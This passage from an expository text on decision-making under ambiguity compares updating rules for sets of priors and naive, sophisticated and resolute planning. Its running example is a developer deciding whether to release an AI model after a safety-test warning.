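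Even that is not guaranteed. In an example of Cheng's, the set contains three priors over three states, and all their mixtures. One prior makes the three states equally likely, another splits the probability evenly between the first and third states, and the last between the second and third. A bet pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while the alternative pays 0.4 in either. Both pay the top prize of 1 in the third state. At the start, a maximin chooser scores the bet at 1/2 and the alternative at 0.6, so she prefers the alternative. When she learns that the third state is ruled out, she keeps only the prior that made all three states equally likely. The bet is then worth 1/2 to her and the alternative 0.4, so her preference reverses.

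The rule also discards priors that predicted the evidence almost as well as the best one. The retirement saver would listen only to the third expert, although the second had given the news a probability of 5/6. The developer would discard the prior 0.09, under which a warning had a probability of 17.2%, compared with 18% for the prior she keeps. Even a nearly worthless test, which gave a warning for 51% of dangerous models and 49% of safe ones, would remove all her ambiguity, because a warning would still reduce her range to the single prior 0.1.

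A clean result is more worrying because the prior that makes it most likely is 0, so she becomes certain that the model is safe. A warning from a second run of the test then can't change her mind. In the opposite order, the warning raises her estimate to 0.5 and the clean result lowers it back to 0.1. If she considers both results together, they are equally likely under every prior, so she keeps the whole range from 0 to 0.1. The same two results lead to three different conclusions, depending on their order and whether she considers them together.

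Kovach calls the influence of early evidence a primacy effect. One remedy, built into the version Heyen studies, is to return to the original set of priors each time evidence arrives and judge every prior on the entire record. Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, offers another for cases where the accuracy of the evidence is in doubt. Tang's rule keeps the form of Bayes' rule but uses the highest probability the signal could have had in each state. The order of independent signals does not affect the result.

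### Compromises between the two

Partial Bayesian updating, Kovach's proposal, keeps every prior that predicted the evidence well enough. The chooser sets a threshold ρ between 0 and 1 and keeps a prior P if

P(E) ≥ ρ × (highest probability that any prior in the set gave to E)

She then applies Bayes' rule to each prior she has kept. This is prior-by-prior updating when ρ = 0 and maximum likelihood updating when ρ = 1.

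Relative maximum-likelihood updating, which is Cheng's, shrinks the whole set towards its best predictors. The chooser picks a number λ from 0 to 1 (Cheng's letter is α, but it has nothing to do with the weight on the worst case) and replaces the set with all mixtures of the form

λ × (a prior with the highest P(E)) + (1 − λ) × (any prior in the set)

before applying Bayes' rule. Here λ = 0 gives prior-by-prior updating and λ = 1 gives maximum likelihood.

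The table applies all four rules to the developer's warning.

| Updating rule | Priors kept | Range after the warning | Score of releasing (α = 1/2) | Values of α that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.45 to 0.6 |
| Partial Bayesian, ρ = 0.8 | 0.055 to 0.1 | 0.34 to 0.5 | −12.2 | below 0.45 |
| Relative maximum likelihood, λ = 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.32 to 0.5 | −11.1 | below 0.45 |
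| Maximum likelihood | 0.1 only | 0.5 | −20 | below 0.45 |

Both compromises let a developer with α = 1/2 keep its plan, even in mild versions (any ρ above about 0.61 or λ above about 0.12). At the settings in the table, though, they cause the same reversals at low α as maximum likelihood does.

Both compromises raise the bottom of a simple range after a warning, but they can give different results when there are more than two states. In one of Kovach's urns, Cheng's rule discards a prior that gave the evidence a probability of 0.8 and keeps one that gave it 0.65, because the second lies between the best predictor and another member of the set. Kovach's rule never discards a prior while keeping one that gave the evidence a lower probability. Under Cheng's rule, the result depends on the shape of the set as well as on likelihood, which makes it harder to justify dropping a particular expert's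 estimate.

Partial updating is a compromise between prior-by-prior updating and maximum likelihood, but it can lead to a preference that neither of them produces. In the same urn, after hearing "not yellow", a maximin bettor is indifferent between red and blue under both of those methods. Prior-by-prior updating puts the probability of red anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, and maximum likelihood puts it at exactly 1/2. Partial updating with ρ = 1/2 gives a range from 0.3 to 0.75, so the lowest probability is 0.3 for red and 0.25 for blue, and she prefers red. For the retirement saver, the same threshold removes the first expert but changes nothing, because the second expert's estimate also updates to 1/5.

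Heyen raises a more general objection to selecting priors by likelihood, which is that it can make a maximin bettor go from valuing a bet less than an expected-utility maximiser does to valuing it more, even though both see the same evidence. In the example, an urn holds one white ball, one black ball and a third that is either white or black. The expected-utility maximiser gives the two possibilities equal probability, while the maximin bettor's set of priors contains every probability from 0 to 1. For a bet that pays 1 if the next ball is black, the expected-utility maximiser would pay up to 1/2 and the maximin bettor only 1/3. Both then see one black ball drawn and put back. The expected-utility maximiser now values the bet at 5/9, or about 0.56. The maximin bettor applies a likelihood threshold of 0.8, which removes every prior that gave the third ball less than a 60% chance of being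 black, and values the bet at 7/12, or about 0.58.

A threshold below 0.75 would prevent this in Heyen's urn, but Heyen proves that for every threshold above zero, there is some urn and sequence of draws for which starting with a wider set of priors leads to more confidence than starting with a narrower one. This matters for catastrophic risks because people choose wide ranges to be careful, and a likelihood-based rule can turn a wide range into grounds for confidence after a short run of good news.

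Newer proposals keep a single best guess alongside the set. Suleymanov (2025) describes a decision-maker with a benchmark prior and a set of plausible priors, who responds to news by revising the benchmark within that set.

Both Kovach and Cheng let their parameter vary with the evidence, so that a chooser can discard fewer priors when the source is unreliable. This is sensible, but someone who sets the parameter after seeing the result can often choose the decision too. A developer with α = 1/2 would release after a warning if ρ is 0.6, but shelve if ρ is 0.65. Prior-by-prior updating on a range that excludes certainty seems the safer default. It can produce reversals, but the developer can find them beforehand with the test in the previous section, and she has fewer settings to adjust.

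### Identical choices before the evidence, different choices after it

Prior-by-prior updating is also hard to apply when α is below 1, because it requires knowing a person's set of priors, and Frick and colleagues show that her choices may not reveal it.

Their example is the pair mentioned earlier, who rank every bet on an event identically although their values of α differ. There are three states. The two people have the same utilities, and each has a set made up of two priors and all the mixtures between them:

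- Ann has α = 3/4, with priors (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) and (1/6, 5/12, 5/12).
- Ben has α = 1, with priors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

(The names are added here.) In both sets the second and third states are always equally likely, so an option's expected utility depends only on the probability of the first state. If an option gets better as that state becomes likelier, Ann's worst case is a probability of 1/6 and her best is 5/6, so she scores the option as if the probability were 3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 1/3. Ben uses his worst case, which is also 1/3. If an option gets worse as the first state becomes likelier, both score it as if the probability were 2/3. They therefore agree about every choice.

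Ann and Ben now learn that the third state is ruled out, and they update prior by prior. Ann's probability for the first state now ranges from 2/7 to 10/11, and Ben's from 1/2 to 4/5. A bet that pays 1 in the first state is now worth 3/4 × 2/7 + 1/4 × 10/11, or about 0.44, to Ann and 0.5 to Ben. If each is offered a sure 0.47 in exchange for the bet, Ann accepts and Ben refuses.

Frick and colleagues work out exactly when this can happen. Take two people with the same utilities, with α₁ no greater than α₂, neither equal to 1/2, and with more than one prior each. They make identical choices at the start only if both values of α lie on the same side of 1/2. When both are above it, the first person's set must be a stretched copy of the second's, containing every combination γ × P + (1 − γ) × Q of priors P and Q from the second set, where

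γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1) ÷ (2α₁ − 1)

For Ann and Ben, γ is 3/2. When α is below 1/2, the relation is reversed and the second set is stretched instead. When α is above 1/2, a lower α therefore goes with a wider set, and the lower α and wider set can offset each other exactly until evidence arrives.

At α = 1/2 many more sets are indistinguishable, and they need not overlap in this orderly way. For example, a colleague of the developer who also has α = 1/2, but a range of 0.04 to 0.06, would agree with her on every choice before the test, because both ranges have their midpoint at 0.05. After a warning the colleague's range is about 0.27 to 0.36. Releasing the model then scores −1.9 for the colleague and 5 for the developer, so the colleague shelves it and the developer releases it.

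Maximum-likelihood updating has the same problem, which is most serious for anyone who infers α and the range from past decisions. An analyst could fit Ann's parameters to Ben's record, find no errors, and still mispredict Ben's response to the next piece of news. An organisation avoids this problem in its own decisions if it writes down its range and α before the evidence arrives, but it should justify the range with evidence about the risk, not by how well the range reproduces earlier decisions.

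As a repair, Frick and colleagues propose recording a second ranking. The first is the usual complete ranking, which shows what the person chooses when she has to choose. The second contains only the comparisons she regards as uncontroversial, where one option has at least as high an expected utility as the other under every prior in her set. It is incomplete because it leaves two options unranked when her priors disagree about which has the higher expected utility.

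Ann and Ben differ in this second ranking. Ann considers the bet on the first state uncontroversially better than a sure amount only if the amount is at most 1/6, while Ben does so for any amount up to 1/3. Asking them which comparisons hold whatever the right prior is would reveal each person's set of priors. If the set contains more than one prior, comparisons between simple two-outcome bets and sure amounts are enough to work out α as well.

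Frick and colleagues link the two rankings with a condition they call security-potential dominance. An option is more secure than another if it uncontroversially matches or beats every sure amount that the other does. It has more potential if every sure amount that uncontroversially matches or beats it also uncontroversially matches or beats the other. The person must choose an option that has both more security and more potential. She satisfies this condition and some standard conditions on each ranking exactly when she follows the α-maxmin rule with the set of priors behind her uncontroversial comparisons. A version of the condition that links her initial uncontroversial ranking to her choices after the evidence implies that she updates that same set prior by prior.

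The repair makes the updated preferences well defined but does not make them consistent with the plan. Even if the developer listed all her uncontroversial comparisons, she would still want to release after a warning.

### Whether α may change with the evidence

The same theorem does not determine what α should be after the evidence arrives, because any value satisfies the conditions. Frick and colleagues suggest that a person's attitude to ambiguity might depend on whether the event was surprising.

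Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2012), in *When is Ambiguity-Attitude Constant?*, argue that news should change the set of priors, which describes the world as the person sees it, but not α, which describes the person. They also suspect that shifts in α are a major cause of dynamic inconsistency. The models they study combine beliefs and α in a single formula, and whether α stays the same depends on how one updates that formula. A generalised form of Bayes' rule can keep α constant, but it does so for every possible piece of evidence only in a narrow class of cases. The counterpart of maximum-likelihood updating keeps α constant for all evidence only when there was no ambiguity to begin with.

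Their preferred class offers another way to handle surprise. The chooser has one probability assignment but gives a weight δ to the possibility that it is wrong, and divides that weight between the worst and best outcomes according to α. After evidence to which the assignment gave probability q, δ becomes δ ÷ (δ + (1 − δ)q). If δ was 0.1 and the evidence had a probability of 0.1, δ rises to about 0.53. She trusts her probability assignment less after the surprise, but α does not change.

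The case for letting α change depends on interpreting it differently. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of rules for imprecise beliefs, reports a proposal to treat α as the decision-maker's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. That would make α a belief, and it would be odd if evidence couldn't change it. But α would then need its own updating rule, and evidence that danger is more likely would be counted twice, in the range and in α, unless someone separated the two effects.

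A fixed α is simpler when others will have to check the decision. After a warning, releasing scores 30 − 50α for the developer, so anyone free to choose α at that point can justify either action. If she wants to be more cautious after bad news, she can write the change into the rule beforehand, such as setting α to 0.5 before the test and 0.65 after a warning. Releasing would then score −2.5, and she would shelve the model as planned.

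## Planning around a predicted reversal: naive and sophisticated choice

A developer who keeps α at 1/2 and updates prior by prior will want to release her model after a warning, whatever she planned at the start. How much worse off this leaves her depends on whether she predicts it.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied the same kind of conflict in a setting with no uncertainty. A person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over several years and gives less weight to pleasures further in the future. If the weight falls at a constant rate, the plan that looks best today still looks best next year. Under any other pattern, she will generally want to revise the plan as the dates draw nearer, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Constant discounting keeps her plan consistent, roughly as expected utility with Bayes' rule does for the developer's.

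Strotz thought people respond in one of three ways. Some, whom he called spendthrifts, don't notice the conflict and keep making plans and dropping them. Others notice it and precommit, by removing some of their later options or arranging a penalty for using them. Those who notice it but can't precommit can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which Strotz called consistent planning. Later writers call the spendthrift naive and the consistent planner sophisticated.

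He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, define both types for decisions made in separate steps. The naive chooser follows this procedure:

1. Score every plan that is still open and find the best.
2. Take the first action in that plan.
3. At the next choice, ignore the old plan and return to step 1.

The sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, which starts from the end of the tree:

1. At each of the last choices, work out which action she will prefer when she gets there, and delete the others.
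2. Move back one choice. Score the plans that remain, using the preferences she will have at that point, and keep the best.
3. Repeat until she reaches the start.

She reasons backwards from the actions she predicts she will take, not from the scores she will give them. At the start, she recalculates what each surviving plan is worth to her at that point. For an expected utility maximiser who uses Bayes' rule, both procedures lead to the plan that looked best at the start.

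### A safer project

Suppose the developer could skip training the model and take on a safer project with a guaranteed utility of 25.2. The rest of the example is unchanged, so at the start "shelve on a warning" still scores 25.3 and "release regardless" still scores 25.

The naive developer compares 25.3 with 25.2 and trains the model. If the test gives a warning, releasing scores 5 and shelving scores 0, so she releases. She also releases if there is no warning, as planned. She has therefore followed "release regardless", which she scored below the project she turned down. She may not discover this for some time, because the probability of a warning is only 10% to 18%, and without one her actions match her plan.

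The sophisticated developer considers the last choices first. She sees that if she trains the model, she will release it after either a warning or a clean result, so she values training it the same as committing to release it. That value is 25, so she takes the safer project.

Her forecast has to include how she will revise her range. With maximum-likelihood updating, she would shelve the model after a warning as planned, so training it would be the right first move. A developer who is wrong about which updating rule her committee will use can predict a reversal that won't happen or miss one that will.

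### What commitment is worth

The developer might also pay an outside body that can block release after a warning. If the safer project is unavailable, the body raises the value of the best plan she can carry out from 25 to 25.3, so she would pay up to 0.3 for it. If the safer project is available, she can already get 25.2, so she would pay no more than 0.1. The naive developer would pay nothing either way, because she expects to shelve the model without help.

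| Developer (α = 1/2, safer project available) | What she does | Score at the start of what she does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Trains, then releases whatever the test shows | 25 |
| Sophisticated, no outside body | Takes the safer project | 25.2 |
| Sophisticated, outside body charges 0.05 | Trains, and the body blocks release after a warning | 25.25 |

The figure of 0.3 comes from weighing a gain against a loss. At the top of her range, a block on release after a warning raises her expected utility from 20 to 23.6. At the bottom, where every warning is a false alarm, the block lowers it from 30 to 27. Without the safer project, the most utility she would give up for the block is 6.6α − 3 for α between about 0.45 and 0.6. This amount rises from zero to almost 1 over that interval, then drops back to zero because above 0.6 she shelves the model even without the block.

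The block must also still bind her after the warning, when she would pay up to 5 to have it lifted, far more than she would have paid to set it up. A body that she could dismiss or buy off would therefore be useless to her, and a fine for releasing after a warning would work only if it were at least 5. As Strotz remarks about people who borrow and later try to default, "Inability to default is the force of the precommitment." A sophisticated developer would also have refused the consultant who offered to make shelving automatic, because she would have foreseen paying later to cancel the arrangement.

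Strotz thought people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to give something up to keep their options open. The developer has the same reason to hesitate. If her engineers found out after a warning that the test equipment had been faulty, the body might still block a release she had good grounds to make. Her tree doesn't include this possibility, so 0.3 is probably too high.

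Commitment can be worth much more in other trees. In an example from Siniscalchi, a maximin bettor wins a prize by naming which of two results, A or B, has occurred, and first sees a signal that reads A or B. Her set of priors consists of two extreme priors and their mixtures. Siniscalchi leaves the error probability as a small ε, which is 0.05 here:

- Under the first prior, the signal and the result are both A with probability 0.9.
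- Under the second prior, they are both B with probability 0.9.
- Under either prior, the signal reads A when the result is B with probability 0.05, and reads B when the result is A with probability 0.05.

The signal is therefore right 90% of the time under every prior in the set. But if it reads A, it is right with a probability of about 95% under the first prior and certainly wrong under the second, where a signal of A occurs only by mistake. Her lowest chance of winning is then 0 if she bets on A and about 5% if she bets on B, so she bets on B. By the same reasoning, she bets on A when the signal reads B. Unless she can commit in advance to following the signal, she always bets against it and wins 10% of the time instead of 90%.

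### What a ranking of trees reveals

An observer can't see a person's beliefs about her own future choices, so it is unclear what evidence would show that she is sophisticated. Theorists have often avoided the question by following Strotz, who wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and treating the decision as a game between these individuals. Siniscalchi instead models a single person who ranks whole decision trees at the start, including trees with an option removed.

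Three versions of the developer's tree, all without the safer project, differ in what she can do after a warning. She can only shelve in the first, only release in the second, and do either in the third. She scores the first at 25.3 and the second at 25. If she is sophisticated, she ranks the third tree equal to the second. She would like to be bound to shelving but sees no value in merely having the option, which makes sense only if she expects to release. If she is naive, she ranks the third tree equal to the first.

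We learn nothing from this comparison if she is indifferent at the start between being held to shelving and being held to releasing. Siniscalchi's general method uses sure payments instead. Suppose that after a warning she can either release the model or accept a payment with utility y. If y is below 5, she treats this tree as if it offered only release, and if y is above 5, as if it offered only the payment. She therefore expects releasing to be worth 5 to her after a warning. The same test with shelving in place of release gives 0, so she must expect to release rather than shelve. Siniscalchi accepts that her predictions could be wrong, and that inferring her actual later preferences from them takes a further assumption.

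Siniscalchi proves that consistent planning follows from a few conditions on how a person ranks decision trees. The main one is that deleting an option she will later reject makes no difference to her now. The result holds for any decision rule and any method of updating. Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005) had earlier given conditions that identify Strotz's consistent planning from a person's preferences over decision problems.

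When α is exactly 0.6, releasing and shelving both score 0 after a warning, so backward induction alone doesn't predict what the developer will do. Consistent planning adds a condition that breaks ties using her preferences at the previous choice point. At the start, "shelve on a warning" scores 24.96 and "release regardless" scores 24, so she shelves.

Siniscalchi shows that, for almost all the usual decision rules, the sure-thing principle returns if the developer must have been indifferent earlier between any two actions that tie at a later choice. This seemingly simpler requirement would therefore rule out Ellsberg's choices. It would also rule out the developer's preferences. With α = 1/2, she is indifferent after a warning between releasing and a sure 5. But at the start, a plan to release after a clean result and receive a sure 5 after a warning scores 26, while "release regardless"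 scores 25.

Treating the developer as one person also affects how we judge a policy. Suppose a regulator proposes an irreversible ban on releasing models after a warning. At the start, a sophisticated developer with α = 1/2 favours the ban, although she expects to resent it if a warning comes. On Siniscalchi's account, her initial preference supports the ban because she has to make the decision at the start. If she is a series of selves with opposed interests, the regulator needs a further standard for weighing those interests against each other. Siniscalchi's account gives a clearer answer, but it does so by letting her earlier preferences decide.

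### Equilibrium among successive selves

In the game version, each point of choice has its own player. A plan is an equilibrium if no player wants to change her action, given that all later players keep to theirs. *Variance strikes back* (2025) calls this the widely accepted version of Strotz's idea for decisions made in separate steps. In a tree like the developer's, backward induction finds the equilibrium.

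Predicting what later selves will do doesn't always make a person more cautious at the start. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) describes a person searching boxes for a prize who wants to minimise her maximum possible regret. She knows that her later selves will search too little, so she may be more likely to start searching than if she could commit to a full plan. With enough boxes, though, she doesn't search at all.

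Decisions made continuously need a different definition, because an action that lasts only an instant changes nothing. The usual solution, which He and Zhou describe, is to give each self control for a short interval and check whether departing from the plan brings any gain per unit of time as the interval shrinks to zero. If the decision also has no final date, there is no last choice to work back from. Huang and Yu (2019), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, address this for α-maxmin choosers deciding when to stop waiting and act. They start from any policy, let each self respond to it, and repeat until the policy no longer changes. There can be several equilibria. In their example of when to exercise an option to invest, choosers with a higher α stop sooner to escape the uncertainty.

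Fan, He and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model*, apply the idea to a whole market. A single investor, who represents everyone in the economy, divides her wealth among a stock, a claim on future wages and a risk-free asset. She doesn't know the average growth rate of total income, so she applies the α-maxmin rule to a range of possible rates. Each of her selves controls the choice at only one instant and correctly predicts what later selves will do. The range never changes, because she learns nothing about the growth rate.

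Fan and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the market has exactly one equilibrium of the well-behaved kind they consider. Prices in it are the same as if the investor had no ambiguity and believed in a single growth rate

μ + θ*σ

where μ is the benchmark growth rate and σ is the volatility of income. The number θ* lies between −κ and κ, where κ measures how much ambiguity she perceives, and it falls as α rises. If her utility is the logarithm of consumption, θ* = (1 − 2α)κ, and the single rate is simply the α-weighted average of the lowest and highest rates in her range. In other cases the weights also depend on how much of her wealth she would consume under each extreme.

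Using American data for 1933 to 2022, they estimate μ at 2.31% and σ at 2.86%, and they set κ at 0.2 to reflect the statistical error in μ. This gives a range for average growth of about 1.74% to 2.88%. With logarithmic utility and α = 0.75, the investor sets prices as if growth were certain to average 2.02%.

An observer who saw only these prices could not tell a sophisticated α-maxmin investor from a slightly pessimistic expected utility maximiser. This holds only if the investor isn't learning about the risk. The developer's choices also fit a single probability of danger at each stage, but after a warning that probability is lower than Bayes' rule implies. The asset-pricing result therefore doesn't show that sophisticated choosers will look consistent when they revise their estimates of risk.

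The model explains actual markets only partly. In the case Fan and colleagues consider realistic, with α at least 1/2 and risk aversion above 1 on the usual scale, more ambiguity or a higher α raises the extra return that investors demand for holding stocks. But matching the historical figure of 3.9% a year requires a risk aversion of about 30 even at the most pessimistic belief that κ = 0.2 allows, compared with 35.5 without ambiguity. Most estimates for real people are between 1 and 10. The model also predicts a stock volatility of about 4.4%, compared with 18% in the data, and in the realistic case ambiguity lowers it further.

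### Does sophistication waste value?

When there are only two choices to make, a sophisticated chooser never does worse than a naive one, judged by her initial preferences. Both will make the same last choice (ties aside), but only the sophisticated chooser takes it into account when she makes the first. With more than two choices, this is no longer guaranteed, because the two choosers can also differ at the choices in between.

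The results for longer decisions are mixed. In a control problem in *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), where the chooser makes continuous adjustments to keep a quantity near a target, the sophisticated strategy has a lower expected cost at the start than the naive one. He and Zhou cite an opposite case from O'Donoghue and Rabin, in which people who overvalue immediate rewards decide when to take a reward. The sophisticated ones tend to take it too early and end up worse off in the long run. Roughly, they know they won't hold out later, so they see little point in holding out now, while the naive ones wait because they wrongly expect to keep waiting. He and Zhou conclude that there is no uniform standard for ranking the types. *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (2023) adds that neither strategy is always Pareto optimal, so some other plan may be better for one of the selves and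 worse for none.

Jaffray and Jeleva object to sophistication even in a tree with two choices. In their example, the chooser plans to go in and be bold, but prefers the cautious option once event E has occurred. With α = 1/2, going in scores 12.5 if she will be bold and 10 if she will be cautious. (These are half the figures given earlier, which added the best and worst payoffs instead of averaging them.) A sophisticated chooser would therefore pay up to 2.5 to have the cautious option removed. But she could get the same payoffs without the fee by going in and declining that option when the time comes, so Jaffray and Jeleva call backward induction a potential source of "unnecessary waste". The same objection applies to the developer who pays 0.05 for the outside body, since she could train the model, shelve it on a warning and save the 0.05 in every state. The objection is weaker against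 her choice of the safer project, which does better than "shelve on a warning" in some states and worse in others.

One reply, from Strotz's account, is that a person's future disobedience limits the plans she can carry out, as her budget does. The developer is physically able to shelve the model after a warning, but she won't if her later choice will follow her later preferences. In that case, "train, shelve on a warning and pay nothing" is as unavailable to her as a plan she can't afford. Comparing it with the plans she can carry out therefore doesn't show that the fee is wasted, and the fee buys her something she would not otherwise get.

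The reply succeeds only if she can't bind her later choices by deciding now. Jaffray and Jeleva assume that she can, and recommend resolute choice, in which she carries out her original plan even when her later preferences oppose it. For a developer with that ability, both the outside body and the safer project would be mistakes, because she could get the full 25.3 without giving anything up. If she only believes she has that ability, she will act as the naive developer does. She will train the model expecting to shelve it if there is a warning, and then release it anyway.

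## Carrying out the original plan: resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out resolute choice in 1990 as an alternative to sophisticated choice. A resolute developer trains her model and, if a warning comes, shelves it as she planned, even though by then she would rather release it. This plan is worth the full 25.3 by the scores she started with.

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains what each type of chooser gives up in McClennen's scheme. The resolute chooser gives up separability, which is close to consequentialism. Someone who took over the developer's model after the warning, with the same α, the same range and no earlier plan, would release it, and separability requires the developer to do the same. The sophisticated chooser keeps separability but treats a plan differently depending on how she has to carry it out.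 She would accept "shelve on a warning" if she could commit to the whole plan with one irrevocable choice, but would reject it if she had to choose again later.

McClennen wanted the person to reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", in a passage that Jaffray and Jeleva quote, rather than have the earlier self simply overrule the later one. The arrangement should be optimal for the selves together, meaning roughly that no alternative would suit one of them better without suiting another worse. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen holds that this gives the later self its incentive to keep the resolution.

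The developer's later self has an incentive to keep the plan only in some cases. If the alternative is to pay an outside body 0.05 to block release after a warning, keeping the plan unaided is better both at the start (25.3 against 25.25) and after a warning (0 against −0.05), so both selves gain. But if the alternative is to train the model and release it whatever the test shows, keeping the plan is better at the start (25.3 against 25) and worse after a warning (0 against 5), so optimality doesn't settle which self should give way.

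Jaffray and Jeleva use a stricter version, root dictatorship, in which preferences at the start (the root of the tree) determine every choice. The developer then shelves in both cases. She applies the α-maxmin rule only once, to whole plans, so she never picks a plan that has a lower expected utility than another under every prior.

### Learning from evidence under a fixed plan

Someone who fixes all her choices in advance can still learn, because her plan can depend on what she observes. Jaffray and Jeleva examined this with an urn in which the proportion of red balls is either p₁ or a higher value, p₂. The chooser sees n draws, with the ball replaced each time, and may then stake m to receive M if the next ball is red. The bet has a positive expected gain if the proportion is p₂ and a negative one if it is p₁. She decides before the first draw how many reds she will need to see to place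 the bet.

They proved that her best plan is to bet if the share of reds in the sample is at least L + R/n, where

L = ln[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₂)] ÷ D

R = ln[α ÷ (1 − α) × (m − p₁M) ÷ (p₂M − m)] ÷ D

D = ln[p₂(1 − p₁) ÷ (p₁(1 − p₂))]

and ln is the natural logarithm. L depends only on the two possible proportions. Her α appears only in R, which she divides by the number of draws, so its influence fades as the sample grows.

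For example, if the proportions are 1/4 and 3/4, the stake is 1 and the payout is 2, then L is 1/2 and R is ln(α ÷ (1 − α)) ÷ ln 9. R equals 1 when α is 0.9 and −1 when α is 0.1. The table shows how many reds she needs to see.

| Draws | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 49 | 50 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 500 | 501 |

After 10 draws, the most cautious of these choosers needs 60% of them to be red, and the boldest needs 40%. After 1,000 draws, the gap between the two is 0.2 percentage points.

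An expected utility maximiser who started with a probability of α for the lower proportion, p₁, would have the same formula. Every betting plan does worst if the proportion is p₁ and best if it is p₂, so α acts as the probability of p₁.

A chooser who updates prior by prior and follows her later preferences does much worse with this urn. Each of her two priors gives probability 1 to a single proportion, so no run of draws can change it. The bet always scores 0.5 − α, so with α above 1/2 she refuses it even after 1,000 reds in a row. The developer with α = 0.25 had the same problem with repeated warnings. If the developer is resolute and can run the test twice, with independent errors, her best plan is to release unless both runs give a warning.

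Resoluteness can't help a maximin chooser in the urn problem, because when α is 1, R is infinite and she never bets, whatever the sample. The result also covers only a simple problem with two possible proportions, and Jaffray and Jeleva present it as a partial answer.

### Payoffs that can no longer occur

A resolute chooser's later actions can depend on things that can no longer happen. In Jaffray and Jeleva's small tree, raising the payoff for event E not occurring from 0 to 10 changes the best plan from bold to cautious for every α between 1/3 and 1. A resolute chooser therefore acts differently after E because of a payoff she can no longer receive.

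Jaffray and Jeleva examined how much this matters in a more realistic problem, in which a driver with wealth of 1,000,000 rents a car in one year and buys one in the next. The chance of losing 40,000 is the same in both years and lies between 0.01 and 0.7. The rental contract includes insurance with a deductible, the part of any loss that the driver pays herself. For the second year she can buy full cover for 4,000. She is somewhat risk-averse and fixes her plan at the start.

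Her best plan is always either to buy cover whatever happens or to buy it only after a loss in the first year. The two plans differ only if the first year passes without a loss, in which case she never pays the deductible. The size of the deductible can still determine whether she then buys cover. With α = 0.31, she buys it if the deductible was 4,000, but not if it was 6,000.

The deductible affects the probability at which each plan has its worst case. Buying cover only after a loss does badly when a safe first year followed by an uninsured loss is likely. With no deductible, this plan's worst case is at a probability of about 0.55. A larger deductible makes a first-year loss more costly and moves the worst case towards 0.7, where the other plan has its worst case.

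Jaffray and Jeleva report that the deductible influences the choice only for α between about 0.22 and 0.33. This range is too wide because, for deductibles above about 12,000, their formula puts the worst case at a probability higher than 0.7, which the driver has ruled out. If the worst case stays within her range of probabilities, the deductible matters only for α between about 0.30 and 0.32. Jaffray and Jeleva conclude that unrealised outcomes have limited influence. That is true for this driver, but the small tree shows that their influence can be much wider in other cases.

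### Keeping only the priors that support the plan

A resolute chooser acts against her later preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, propose revising the set of priors so that her later preferences agree with the plan. Their method is for a maximin chooser, and the version that keeps as many priors as possible works like this:

1. Find the best plan at the start.
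2. When evidence arrives, list the available plans that match the chosen one in every situation the evidence has ruled out.
3. Find the priors under which the chosen plan has at least as high an expected utility as every plan on the list.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to those priors and note the lowest expected utility that any of them now gives the chosen plan.
5. Apply Bayes' rule to the whole original set and keep every updated prior that gives the chosen plan at least that much.

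Suppose the maximin bettor facing Ellsberg's urn, which has 30 red balls, learns that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow would have won, she had planned to bet on black. Black is at least as good as red only if there are 30 or more black balls, so she keeps only those priors. The probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1/2. Black has at least a 1/2 chance of winning and red at least a 1/3 chance, so she still prefers black. If yellow would have lost, she had planned to bet on red, so she keeps only the priors with 30 or fewer black balls. The probability of red is then between 1/2 and 1, and she still prefers red. Prior-by-prior updating reversed the first plan.

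The priors she keeps also depend on options she doesn't take. Suppose that after hearing "not yellow" she could instead accept a sure 0.6. Her best plans at the start would be the same, but she could now keep only priors that make her planned bet worth at least 0.6. That requires at least 45 black balls if yellow would have won, and at most 20 if yellow would have lost. Hanany and Klibanoff use a similar example, and prove that any consistent rule of this kind for maximin choosers must sometimes depend on the options available.

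They guarantee only that the original plan remains at least as good as the alternatives, so it may tie with them. In the example, if she keeps every prior the method allows, the planned bet and the sure 0.6 both score 0.6. No rule in the family studied ensures that someone who strictly prefers a plan at the start will strictly prefer to carry it out.

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the approach to rules that never rank a mixture of two options below the worse of the two. The α-maxmin rule can fail this condition when α is below 1. With α = 0.25, bets on black and on yellow each score 0.5 at the start, but tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees a 1/3 probability of winning, so it scores only 1/3. Hanany and Klibanoff say that consistent ways of updating are easy to find for rules that fail the condition, but that describing them in general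 is outside the paper's scope.

Some intermediate values of α are still manageable. When the set of priors is a simple range and α is at least 1/2, the chooser ranks every plan as a maximin chooser with a narrower range would. Ben's set of priors was a narrower version of Ann's in this sense. For example, a developer with α = 0.55 and a range of 0 to 0.1 ranks plans like a maximin chooser with a range of 0.045 to 0.055. She could therefore adopt that description at the start and use the 2007 method.

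She could also keep her α and choose directly which priors to keep. With α = 1/2, if she drops every prior below about 0.012, her range after a warning is 0.1 to 0.5. Releasing then scores 0, the same as shelving, so she can follow her plan. A developer with α = 0.25 had planned to release even after a warning, so she can keep the whole range of priors. Maximum-likelihood updating would have made her reverse that plan.

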